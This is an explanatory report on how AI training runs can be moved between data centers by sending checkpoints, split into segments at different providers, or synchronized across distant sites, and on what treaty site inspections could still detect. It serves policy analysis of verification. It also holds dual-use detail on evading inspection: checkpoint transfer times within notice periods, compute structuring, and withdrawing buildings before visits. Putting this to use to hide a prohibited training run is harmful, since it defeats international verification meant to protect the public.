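# Moving or spreading an AI training run across data centers, and what site inspections can still detect

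## What site inspections check, and how a training run can be in more than one place

Each side of an agreement to limit AI training needs a way to check on the other. One candidate is the site inspection, in which inspectors enter a data center, count the hardware and try to establish what the operator uses it for. Plans for such inspections were developed for a training run, the computation that produces one AI model, that stays in one very large building for weeks or months. An operator can instead stop a run at one site and continue it at another, or train one model at several distant sites at the same time. Inspectors who visit one site may then find only part of a run, or none.

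### What a training run consists of

A model is a long list of numbers called weights or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training begins with weights that produce gibberish and improves them in small steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of data (for a language model, mostly text) through the model, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and compute a gradient, which is a list of adjustments, one for each weight. A procedure called the optimizer then applies the adjustments, taking into account its running record of earlier gradients.

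A single chip would need centuries to train a large model, so operators divide the work among thousands of chips. One common method is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. A copy and its chips are called a replica. Each replica processes different data, and the replicas then average their gradients so they all start the next step with identical weights.

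The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, a set of files containing everything needed to continue the run: the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data. Operators do this even if they don't plan to move the run, because chip failures are common in a cluster of thousands. Any large enough group of suitable chips, wherever they are, can load the checkpoint and continue the run.

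Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Because chips differ in speed, policy proposals usually give chip counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' combined speed.

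The other important quantity is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves over a link. File sizes are measured in bytes, which are eight bits each, and link speeds in bits per second. A megabit per second (Mbps) is a million bits per second, a gigabit (Gbps) a billion, a terabit (Tbps) a trillion and a petabit (Pbps) a thousand trillion. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a gradient that uses two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Sending it once takes about four and a half hours at 100 Mbps, 27 minutes at 1 Gbps, 1.6 seconds at 1 Tbps and less than two thousandths of a second at 1 Pbps.

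### What the inspections would be for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed published proposal and includes a full draft treaty with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold off developing AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

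These limits are low. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The definition of a run is also broad, covering the long first phase on bulk data as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks). FLOP are counted in the operator's number format or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that switching to a less precise format does not lower the count.

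No one can tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run has used, so the draft tracks chips instead. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Declared facilities would be under continuous watch. The draft lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to check the declarations. A party with credible information about a suspected site can request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. A party would face at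 most 20 such visits a year. Each visit also needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. This is a serious weakness because the regime's main purpose is to let those two countries check on each other, though the draft also has each of them run its own intelligence effort.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the low-tech version of an inspection, in which visitors count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. A count shows how much computing capacity a site has, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one (inference). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*,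 similarly expect inspections to reveal the size of a data center and whether its hardware meets agreed rules, but think that detecting an unauthorized run would probably also require chips that log their own activity.

No AI agreement with on-site inspections appears to be in force as of December 2026. The closest to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and doesn't cap training. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

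The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 sets voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is one page long, was signed by six firms and states no consequences for a firm that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported the July signing of an agreement on a global AI organization, which has no known inspection powers. Arms control specialists still write about an AI treaty as a hypothetical. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) set aside whether a treaty is politically achievable and ask what inspections it would need.

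### Why the plans assumed one building

The assumption had a sound technical basis, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) illustrate with a calculation in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In their example, replicas need four seconds to work through a batch and one second to combine their results, so communication takes a tolerable fifth of the time. If the replicas were in different places and connected over the public internet, combining the results would take 60 seconds. The chips would then do useful work for four seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time, which is equivalent to leaving fifteen of every sixteen chips idle. As long as replicas had to combine their results at every step, it was more economical to put all the chips in one building with very fast links between them.

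Buildings of that kind are hard to miss. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest training runs in mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Sites that large need substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, and roughly estimated how hard each cluster would be to find.

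| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

The clusters that could break the ban fastest are also the easiest to find, and a cluster small enough to escape notice would need months or years. Inspection looked workable largely because of this match between danger and visibility. (The top rows also show why the draft puts inspectors in large declared sites permanently. A visit on 24 hours' notice would come too late for a cluster that can cross the line in an afternoon.)

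The match holds only if each cluster works alone. A hundred groups of 100 chips have the same total computing speed as 10,000 chips in one hall. If the groups can work together efficiently over long-distance links, they reach the limit in days, and clusters of that size are becoming difficult to find. Each group would still be large enough to require registration, but a party that means to cheat will not register it.

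### Two ways for a run to be elsewhere

Relocation means stopping a run at one site and continuing it from a checkpoint at another. The run is in only one place at any given moment, so inspectors in the right building at the right time could in principle see all of it. But the run can move faster than a visit can be arranged. The draft treaty's controls on movement deal mainly with physical things: notice before chips change sites, searches of people and vehicles leaving a suspected site, and a ban on rotating small unmonitored groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Relocating a run transfers data and leaves the chips in place. Inspectors who then visited the original site would find a working data center with all its hardware, either idle or doing something permitted.

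Relocating a training run requires a second set of chips that can take it over. If those chips are in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, the operator has only moved the run from one monitored site to another. Relocation helps a violator when the second site is undeclared or poorly monitored, so its value depends on how complete the register is.

In multi-site training, each site typically holds one or more replicas of the model, trains them on its own share of the data, and exchanges updates with the other sites. Inspectors with full access to one site would therefore find a complete model but only a fraction of the computation. Suppose an operator spreads a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, evenly over four sites. The run is illegal under the draft, but accurate records from any one site would show only 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the permitted maximum. A run of that size would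 still need prior approval, so inspectors would have reason to ask questions if nobody had declared it, but the records alone would not prove that the full run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

Companies began training models across multiple sites because it is easier to supply several smaller sites with the power that frontier models need than one enormous site. Kryś and colleagues cite Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as models that Google and OpenAI trained across several data centers, though the companies have not disclosed the distances involved. A ban would add a second motive, which is to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions large runs will mostly stay in a few big data centers, but that a state trying to get around a ban would train covertly, for instance by spreading the run widely. They conclude that it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centers,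 and that tracking chips is more reliable than trying to find secret buildings. If they are right, inspectors should not expect training after an agreement to look like training before it.

In both maneuvers, a single operator controls all the sites. Policy debates often confuse multi-site training, in which one central entity coordinates several distant pools of chips, with decentralized training, in which many independent parties contribute machines over the internet and no central entity is in charge. Kryś and colleagues, who call multi-site training "distributed training", wrote their paper partly to separate the two. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips spread over different continents. Those models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size. As of 2025, nobody had built a training system with no central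 control at all, though some developers say they aim to.

Training across one operator's sites and fully decentralized training use much the same technical methods, but they present inspectors with different problems. A company or government that trains at ten sites has managers, staff, electricity contracts and a legal address, so an inspector who finds one site has someone to question about the other nine. A fully decentralized run would have no such person, and shutting down one contributor would not stop it. The single operator is the more pressing concern for an agreement between states, because a government that wanted to violate the agreement would presumably want to keep control of the result.

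Sources disagree about how badly this damages inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, says the trend is unfavorable for any mechanism that depends on seeing whole clusters, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that developers could already exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware too small to trigger monitoring, though at a price few would now choose to pay. It also concludes that chip registries, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and intelligence work could together make such runs detectable again. Neither paper settles how much inspecting a single facility contributes when a run is spread across several.

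## Moving a run by sending its checkpoint to another data center

Hardware failures routinely force operators of large clusters to stop and restart training runs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from the Korean infrastructure company Lablup. After an interruption, the operator typically sets aside the faulty machines, loads the last checkpoint and continues. Moving the run adds one step to this routine, which is sending the checkpoint to another site.

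To move a run, the operator has the chips finish their current training step and write the checkpoint to storage, then copies the files to the second site. Each chip there loads its part of the model into memory, and training resumes at the same position in the data.

*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduling system that can automatically stop a live job, move it to another data center or region, and resume it exactly where it stopped, with no changes to the user's code. In a test on a language model with 8 billion parameters running on 32 workers, the move took 141 seconds, including 98 seconds to upload the files to cloud storage and download them again. Restarting the job on half as many chips took 228 seconds. The second site therefore doesn't need to match the first, although a run on fewer chips slows down roughly in proportion.

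### How large a checkpoint is

A frontier model is more than a hundred times larger than the one Microsoft moved, and its checkpoint is correspondingly larger. Most of a checkpoint is optimizer data. The standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Most large runs also use mixed precision, in which the chips compute with 16-bit weights for speed but keep a second, 32-bit copy because very small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding.

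*ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way of dividing this data among chips, counts 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy of the weight and 4 for each of the two averages. A checkpoint saved between steps doesn't need the gradient, which leaves 14 bytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 14. An operator can leave out the 16-bit weight too, since it is just the 32-bit one rounded, and store only 12 bytes. The position in the data and the learning-rate schedule, which *FastPersist* (2024) lists among the contents of a checkpoint, add very little.

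A model with one trillion parameters therefore has a checkpoint of 12 to 14 terabytes (TB). Published checkpoints fit this estimate. The trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) had a 13.8 TB checkpoint. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 gigabytes (GB) for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. Lablup measured 1,295 GB for a model with 102 billion parameters, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. Some current models are larger. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) includes benchmarks on an internal model with two trillion parameters, whose checkpoint would be 24 to 28 TB by the same arithmetic.

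These figures are the same whether a model is trained on 1,000 chips or 100,000. The replicas are identical after each step, so the operator needs to save only one copy, as Tomei, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Green Distributed AI Training*.

### How long the transfer takes

The transfer time is the size of the checkpoint in bits divided by the bandwidth of the link. A 12 TB checkpoint is 96 trillion bits. The table compares this checkpoint with those of Lablup's smaller model and a model of two trillion parameters, at 12 bytes per parameter.

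| Link speed | 102 billion parameters (1.3 TB) | 1 trillion parameters (12 TB) | 2 trillion parameters (24 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps | 26 seconds | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 Gbps | 1.7 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 25 Gbps | 7 minutes | 64 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 1 Gbps | 2.9 hours | 27 hours | 53 hours |
| 60 Mbps | 2 days | 18 days | 37 days |

These times assume that no other traffic uses the link and that storage at both ends keeps up. Storage could be slower than the link in the top row, since Lablup's system averaged 40 GB per second (320 Gbps) while saving checkpoints. Even the fastest link in the table is slow by data center standards. In the cluster that *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* describes, each chip has an 800 Gbps network connection.

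The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a host country 24 hours to open a suspected site. In that time, an operator could send a 12 TB checkpoint to another data center over a 1.1 Gbps link. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and sending the checkpoint in that time would require 2.2 Gbps. At 25 Gbps, the transfer would take about an hour. The operator might also know about the visit before the 24 hours begin, because the suspected country may have a seat on the council that approves it.

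Wasil and colleagues note that short-notice visits come from chemical weapons inspections. Nobody can empty and clean a chemical plant in an hour, but a developer may be able to send a training run's checkpoint to another data center in that time.

Moving a run to avoid a visit only makes sense if the run lasts much longer than the notice period. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 1.2 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents, so it would be nearly finished before inspectors got in. On 1,000 chips it would take 12 days, so a move could save most of the run. Runs near the treaty's limit also tend to train smaller models than the trillion-parameter example. Lablup's model could be sent over a 1 Gbps link in under three hours.

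An operator can send checkpoints before the notice arrives. The system built by Han and colleagues regularly copies complete checkpoints to remote storage in the background while training continues, in case a whole rack of machines fails. If the second site already has a recent copy, the operator loses only the training done since that copy was made. Inspectors therefore can't assume that moving a run will take at least as long as transferring a checkpoint, and a cap on bandwidth between sites would have to be low enough to slow these advance copies too.

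Operators can also carry the data on hard drives. A car carrying 12 TB on a four-hour drive moves it at an average of 6.7 Gbps, not counting the time to copy the files on and off the drives. In a similar case involving training data, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. The drives held 80 TB of data for training a model on about 300 servers that the engineers' employer had rented there. They flew because they thought it would be faster than sending the data online, according to The Wall Street Journal's article of the same name. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

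A 12 TB checkpoint would fit on nine of those drives. Officials who search vehicles leaving a suspected site might find the drives, but they would miss a checkpoint sent over fiber or driven out the day before.

### What each move costs in time

Saving and loading a checkpoint add relatively little time. In Lablup's run on 60 servers with eight chips each, saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds, and the operators saved one about every two and a quarter hours during the main phase of training. Loading the checkpoint and the training data after a restart took 33 minutes on average.

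But restarts often fail. Lablup studied 12 sequences of automatic restart attempts, and only a third got the run working again. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. These restarts were on a cluster the team already knew well. Three hours per move is a reasonable estimate for a second site that is ready and well tested, with an hour for the transfer at 25 Gbps and about two hours for the restart.

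The share of time lost to relocation is:

moves × (transfer time + restart time) ÷ length of the run

Twelve moves of three hours each take 36 hours, or 1.5% of a run that lasts 100 days. Lablup put the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work at 2.2% of its main training phase, so an operator could move a run every eight days and lose a smaller share of time. Moving every day would take 12.5% of the time. A slow link has a larger effect. At 1 Gbps, twelve moves would take about 14% of the 100 days, and at 60 Mbps the transfers alone would take longer than the run.

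Tomei and colleagues are less optimistic about moving large runs. They want to shift AI jobs between small data centers to follow surplus renewable power, and they only analyze jobs that fit on one chip because they say collecting and sending the state of a larger job would take too long. The surplus typically lasts 2.5 to 9.5 hours, and they need each move to take less than a tenth of that time. But an operator avoiding inspectors might move a run only once a week or once a month, and can tolerate a much longer interruption. Microsoft's tests also included jobs that divide a model among many chips, so dividing a model doesn't in itself prevent a move.

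### What the second site needs

A fast link is therefore fairly easy to arrange. Finding somewhere to send the run is harder, because the second site needs enough free chips of a suitable kind, the training data, and software that works on its cluster. In the Malaysian case, the flight took hours, but people involved told The Wall Street Journal that such projects took months of preparation.

A well-run cluster has few free chips. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers, and jobs using 60 of them ran about 96.6% of the time. The other three were spares for failures, so an arriving run of similar size would not have fit.

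An operator can keep a second site idle on standby, but this is expensive. Scher and colleagues' estimate implies a 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100. At that price, a standby cluster of 10,000 chips costs about $310 million and one of 100,000 costs about $3.1 billion, before buildings and power. A full-size idle duplicate doubles the hardware the operator has to buy for one run.

The cheaper option is to use the second site for permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an existing model, and to swap the two jobs when the run has to move. The first site then takes over serving users, so neither site sits idle. Shukla and colleagues designed Microsoft's system for this kind of sharing. It treats chips around the world as one pool, uses spare capacity for either training or inference, and shrinks or stops training jobs when more users arrive. *Direct Model State Migration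 for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports moving training jobs between chips within seconds on clusters that also do inference, without first saving a checkpoint to storage. That system uses the fast network inside a cluster, so it mainly shows that chips can change jobs quickly once the data has reached the site.

If swapping the training run with inference work at a second site works well, standby capacity costs a small fraction of what an idle cluster would, and inspectors at the first site would find busy chips doing legitimate work. But inference drops at the second site at about the time it rises at the first, and someone with records from both could notice.

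Software is a less obvious obstacle. The model in Lablup's report was one of the first trained on a new generation of NVIDIA chips. The team ran into compilers that didn't support the chips, a loss of speed when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, and a data-loading fault that made one start-up take more than eight hours. A storage bottleneck that hadn't shown up in tests with two to four servers also appeared at about 60. An operator can't be confident that a site will work until the site has run the job at close to full size. A rehearsal that large uses a lot of power and involves many people, so intelligence services or whistleblowers could notice it before any inspection.

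There are also few places to move the largest runs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run. Such a run could need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, according to projections that Kryś and colleagues cite. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find large sites, including satellite and aerial photographs, infrared images, news reports, social media posts, and records from companies that supply specialized data center equipment. It also proposes checking the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

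If inspectors know every site that could take over a frontier run, they can watch them all and inspect them simultaneously, leaving the run nowhere to move. This argument is much weaker at the draft treaty's limit, where 1,000 chips are enough for a banned run and inspectors may not be able to find a cluster that small. Relocation is therefore manageable for runs that need the largest data centers but a more serious problem for runs just above a low limit.

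### Cutting a run into segments at different providers

An operator might also move a run to keep any single provider from seeing how large it is. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. In the sequential version, a customer trains for a while at one cloud provider, stops before reaching the reporting threshold, and continues from the partly trained weights under another account or at another provider, so each segment looks like a modest job. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable way to get around a threshold, because the training hardly changes.

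The defense Seferis and Fist propose relies mostly on information that providers already have. Providers know which chips a customer rents and for how long, and they can measure energy use and the data going in and out. Seferis and Fist would also have them verify customers' identities and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. They assume that developers want a finished model within about 18 months, so they consider a rule good enough if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more.

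The provider first sorts jobs by comparing each one with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three, or that the customer declares as training, counts as training. A job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training, and the provider clears the rest. The limits are deliberately low. If a law requires reports at 10^26 operations, as a since-revoked US executive order did, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs at 10^24. They would set the limit on operations per second so low that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, roughly what 1,100 H100s can do at full 16-bit speed.

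The second step adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. Suppose a customer divides a run of 2 × 10^26 operations into 25 segments of 8 × 10^24. Each segment is less than a tenth of the reporting threshold but exceeds 10^24, so the providers flag all of them and the total triggers an inspection. If the customer cuts the run into 250 segments instead, each falls below 10^24. But the customer would also have to use fewer than about 1,100 H100s at a time to stay under the speed limit, and running the segments one after another would take six years. Adding fake activity to make training look like something else doesn't help much either, because it only raises the totals.

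The argument is convincing for commercial clouds if its assumptions hold, but Seferis and Fist report no tests on real workloads, and they note that the available public datasets don't represent frontier training. The totals also depend on recognizing the same customer every time. Someone who rents through several front companies, or from a provider that doesn't share its records, would split the total. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers only partly share such information today and that the main obstacle is political. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring. A government that trains in its own data centers has no independent provider to report it, and that may be the most important case for an agreement between states.

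The method also becomes harder to apply as the threshold falls. For the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same three-year rule gives a speed limit equal to about 11 H100s. This is close to the draft's registration threshold of 16, which suggests that the two approaches give similar answers about what size of cluster matters. But far more than ten companies can rent out 11 chips, and many ordinary customers use that number. Regulators would need records from all these providers and would have to sort through many more false alarms.

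## Training one model at several data centers with synchronization at every step

An operator can also train one model at several sites at once, rather than moving the whole run from one site to another. The most direct way is ordinary data parallelism, with replicas of the model in different data centers averaging their gradients after every batch. The mathematics is the same as in a single building, so the finished model should be just as good. However, separating the replicas requires more network equipment and makes chips spend more time waiting.

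### How the sites stay in step

At the start of each step, the operator divides a batch of data among the sites according to their computing power. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of a campus with 75,000 chips, which would get about three-quarters as much data as one with 100,000. Each site computes a gradient on its share, and the operator then averages the gradients, giving more weight to the sites that processed more data.

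Ring all-reduce is a common way to combine gradients that uses less bandwidth than sending every gradient to every other site. It arranges the sites in a circle and links each one only to its two neighbors. Suppose there are four sites, A to D, and each cuts its gradient into four pieces. A sends its first piece to B, which adds its own first piece and passes the sum to C. C does the same and passes the sum to D, which adds its own piece to complete the total. D then sends the total around the circle until every site has it. The other three pieces start from B, C and D at the same time, so all the links are used at once. If the sites send data both ways around the circle, each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction per step, however many sites there are.

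Each data center has thousands of chips, and sending every chip's gradients over the long links would overload the links. In NVIDIA's method, the chips within each data center first combine their gradients. The data centers then exchange the combined results, and each distributes the total to its own chips.

No site can begin the next step until the exchange finishes. Patel and colleagues point out that one chip running 10% slower slows the whole run by 10%. A slow link likewise delays every site.

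### Bandwidth and latency

The time for one exchange has two parts:

exchange time = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth) + latency

The first part is the time it takes to push the gradient through the link, and an operator can shorten it by adding fibers. Latency is the delay before data sent from one end reaches the other, and it depends mainly on distance. Light takes about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel a kilometer in glass, no matter how many fibers there are. A signal needs about 43 milliseconds (ms) to cross the United States and return, according to Patel and colleagues. They expect latency to be the tighter limit in the long run, because extra fibers add little to the cost of a cable. Most of that cost is permits and digging, so a trench with 1,000 pairs of fibers costs only slightly more than one with 200.

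Latency slows training most when data has to cross a long link many times in succession. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) simulated training jobs based on Meta's. In these simulations, a one-millisecond delay between buildings slowed training badly when 1,024 chips passed small pieces of data around one large ring. Combining gradients inside each building first should avoid most of this slowdown, since the ring then has one stop per building instead of one per chip.

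### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

The most detailed public example is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025. Epoch AI calls the method decentralized, though one company would run every site. The example is a company that wants 10 gigawatts for a single run and can't get it in one place. It would build a data center near each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and connect the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, with roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in use at the time.

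The company would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days. The time allowed for each exchange depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra data barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to estimate that size at 1.1 billion tokens. With batches that large, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed the exchange to take 5% of each step, or about 250 ms.

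At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits, which a 6 Pbps link can carry in about 190 ms. Latency over 4,800 km adds 24 ms, for a total of about 220 ms. If the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take up to five days longer than in a single building. The actual delay would be shorter, because sites can send the gradients for some layers while still computing the others.

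A 6 Pbps link is affordable on land, even though it has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. Digging costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber about $6,700 per kilometer, which together come to $290 million for the whole ring. Network switches add $120 million, for a total of $410 million. That is about 0.5% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, not counting another $150 billion for servers.

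This estimate leaves out some expensive equipment. Long-distance links need transponders, which convert data into light signals strong enough to travel far, and Patel and colleagues say they cost much more than the equivalent parts inside a data center. The design would need about 345,000 of them, one at each end of every 800 Gbps channel. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, which is far more than the cost of the rest of the network but only 4% of construction costs. The design's latency figure may also be too low. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 ms between sites 1,000 km apart, about twice what the distance alone implies. But even with double the latency, the exchange in Epoch AI's design would take about 240 ms, which is within the limit.

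Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get the power for it. Separate sites add points of failure, make the software more complex and require permits from several authorities.

### The same method on slower links

Synchronizing at every step would take far too long over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, trained by participants who can each upload at 60 Mbps. Sending and receiving one gradient at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days, so a run of about 235,000 steps would last about 5,000 years.

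The next table is for the same model and number of steps, but with 16-bit gradients and a ring, as in the 10-gigawatt design. These changes cut the data sent to a quarter. The table excludes latency and computing time.

| Link speed | One exchange | All 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps | 2 days | 1,300 years |
| 10 Gbps | 18 minutes | 8 years |
| 100 Gbps | 1.8 minutes | 10 months |
| 1 Tbps | 11 seconds | 29 days |
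| 10 Tbps | 1.1 seconds | 3 days |

Epoch AI gives 10 Gbps as the speed of a business internet connection. An operator needs about a hundred times that to finish a model of this size in a month or two, unless it uses methods that reduce communication between replicas. Moving a run requires far less bandwidth because the operator sends one checkpoint per move instead of a gradient every few seconds, so a 25 Gbps link is ample for a move even though it is far too slow for this kind of training.

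### Training across neighboring buildings

Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on groups of chips called SuperPods in multiple data centers, according to the company's report *Gemini* (2023). Google divided the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism across SuperPods. It used synchronous data parallelism again for a later model, across groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

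Neither report gives the distances between the data centers. Epoch AI suspects that the chips used to train Gemini 2.5 were in two to four buildings close together, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. Patel and colleagues identified three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

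Google's software can also drop hardware during a run. When a group of chips failed during the training of Gemini 2.5, the system lost tens of seconds and continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of its normal speed. Google built this feature because hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. An operator with similar software could probably withdraw a whole building from a run shortly before a visit and continue training at the other sites. Training would slow down, but the operator would avoid the file transfer and restart that relocation requires.

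Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several, according to Li and colleagues. Meta emptied five adjacent data centers and dug new fiber trenches for one cluster of 129,000 H100s, Converge Digest reported. In Meta's 100,000-chip jobs, about 11% of network traffic crosses between buildings. The links between buildings have only a third to an eighth of the capacity the chips would need if they all sent data at full speed. Data parallelism tolerates this limited capacity well because the chips can exchange much of the data while computing.

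However, a building may not hold a complete copy of the model. Li and colleagues also tested pipeline parallelism, in which different buildings hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to each other. They found that it works better for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized parts ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Adding experts makes the gradient larger but leaves the intermediate results the same size. In a test on 128 H100s with 128 experts and a very restricted link, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster than data parallelism. For models without experts, data parallelism was usually as good or better. Many large models now use experts, so inspectors who visit one building in a run may find only some of the model's layers, which would not work on their own.

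### Training across distant regions

There is less public evidence about sites hundreds of kilometers apart. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company couldn't get enough computing power for GPT-4.5 in one cluster and "had to go to multicluster training", according to a transcript quoted in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the company trained it on Microsoft's supercomputers, so the clusters could have been next door to each other or in different states.

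In the clearest measurement, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first all in Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed. NVIDIA doesn't give the link's bandwidth, so the test can't confirm how much such a run needs. The test was also small compared with a frontier cluster. But 1,000 H100s are enough to break the draft treaty's limit, so synchronous training over 1,000 km has already worked on a larger cluster than a violator would need.

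Microsoft is building for this on a much larger scale. Its announcement, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, describes a dedicated network that joins its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta and will later connect others. The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other purposes. Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's more technical *Infinite scale* (2025) names a model trained at both sites at once. OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers, but that does not show whether any single run spans more than one site.

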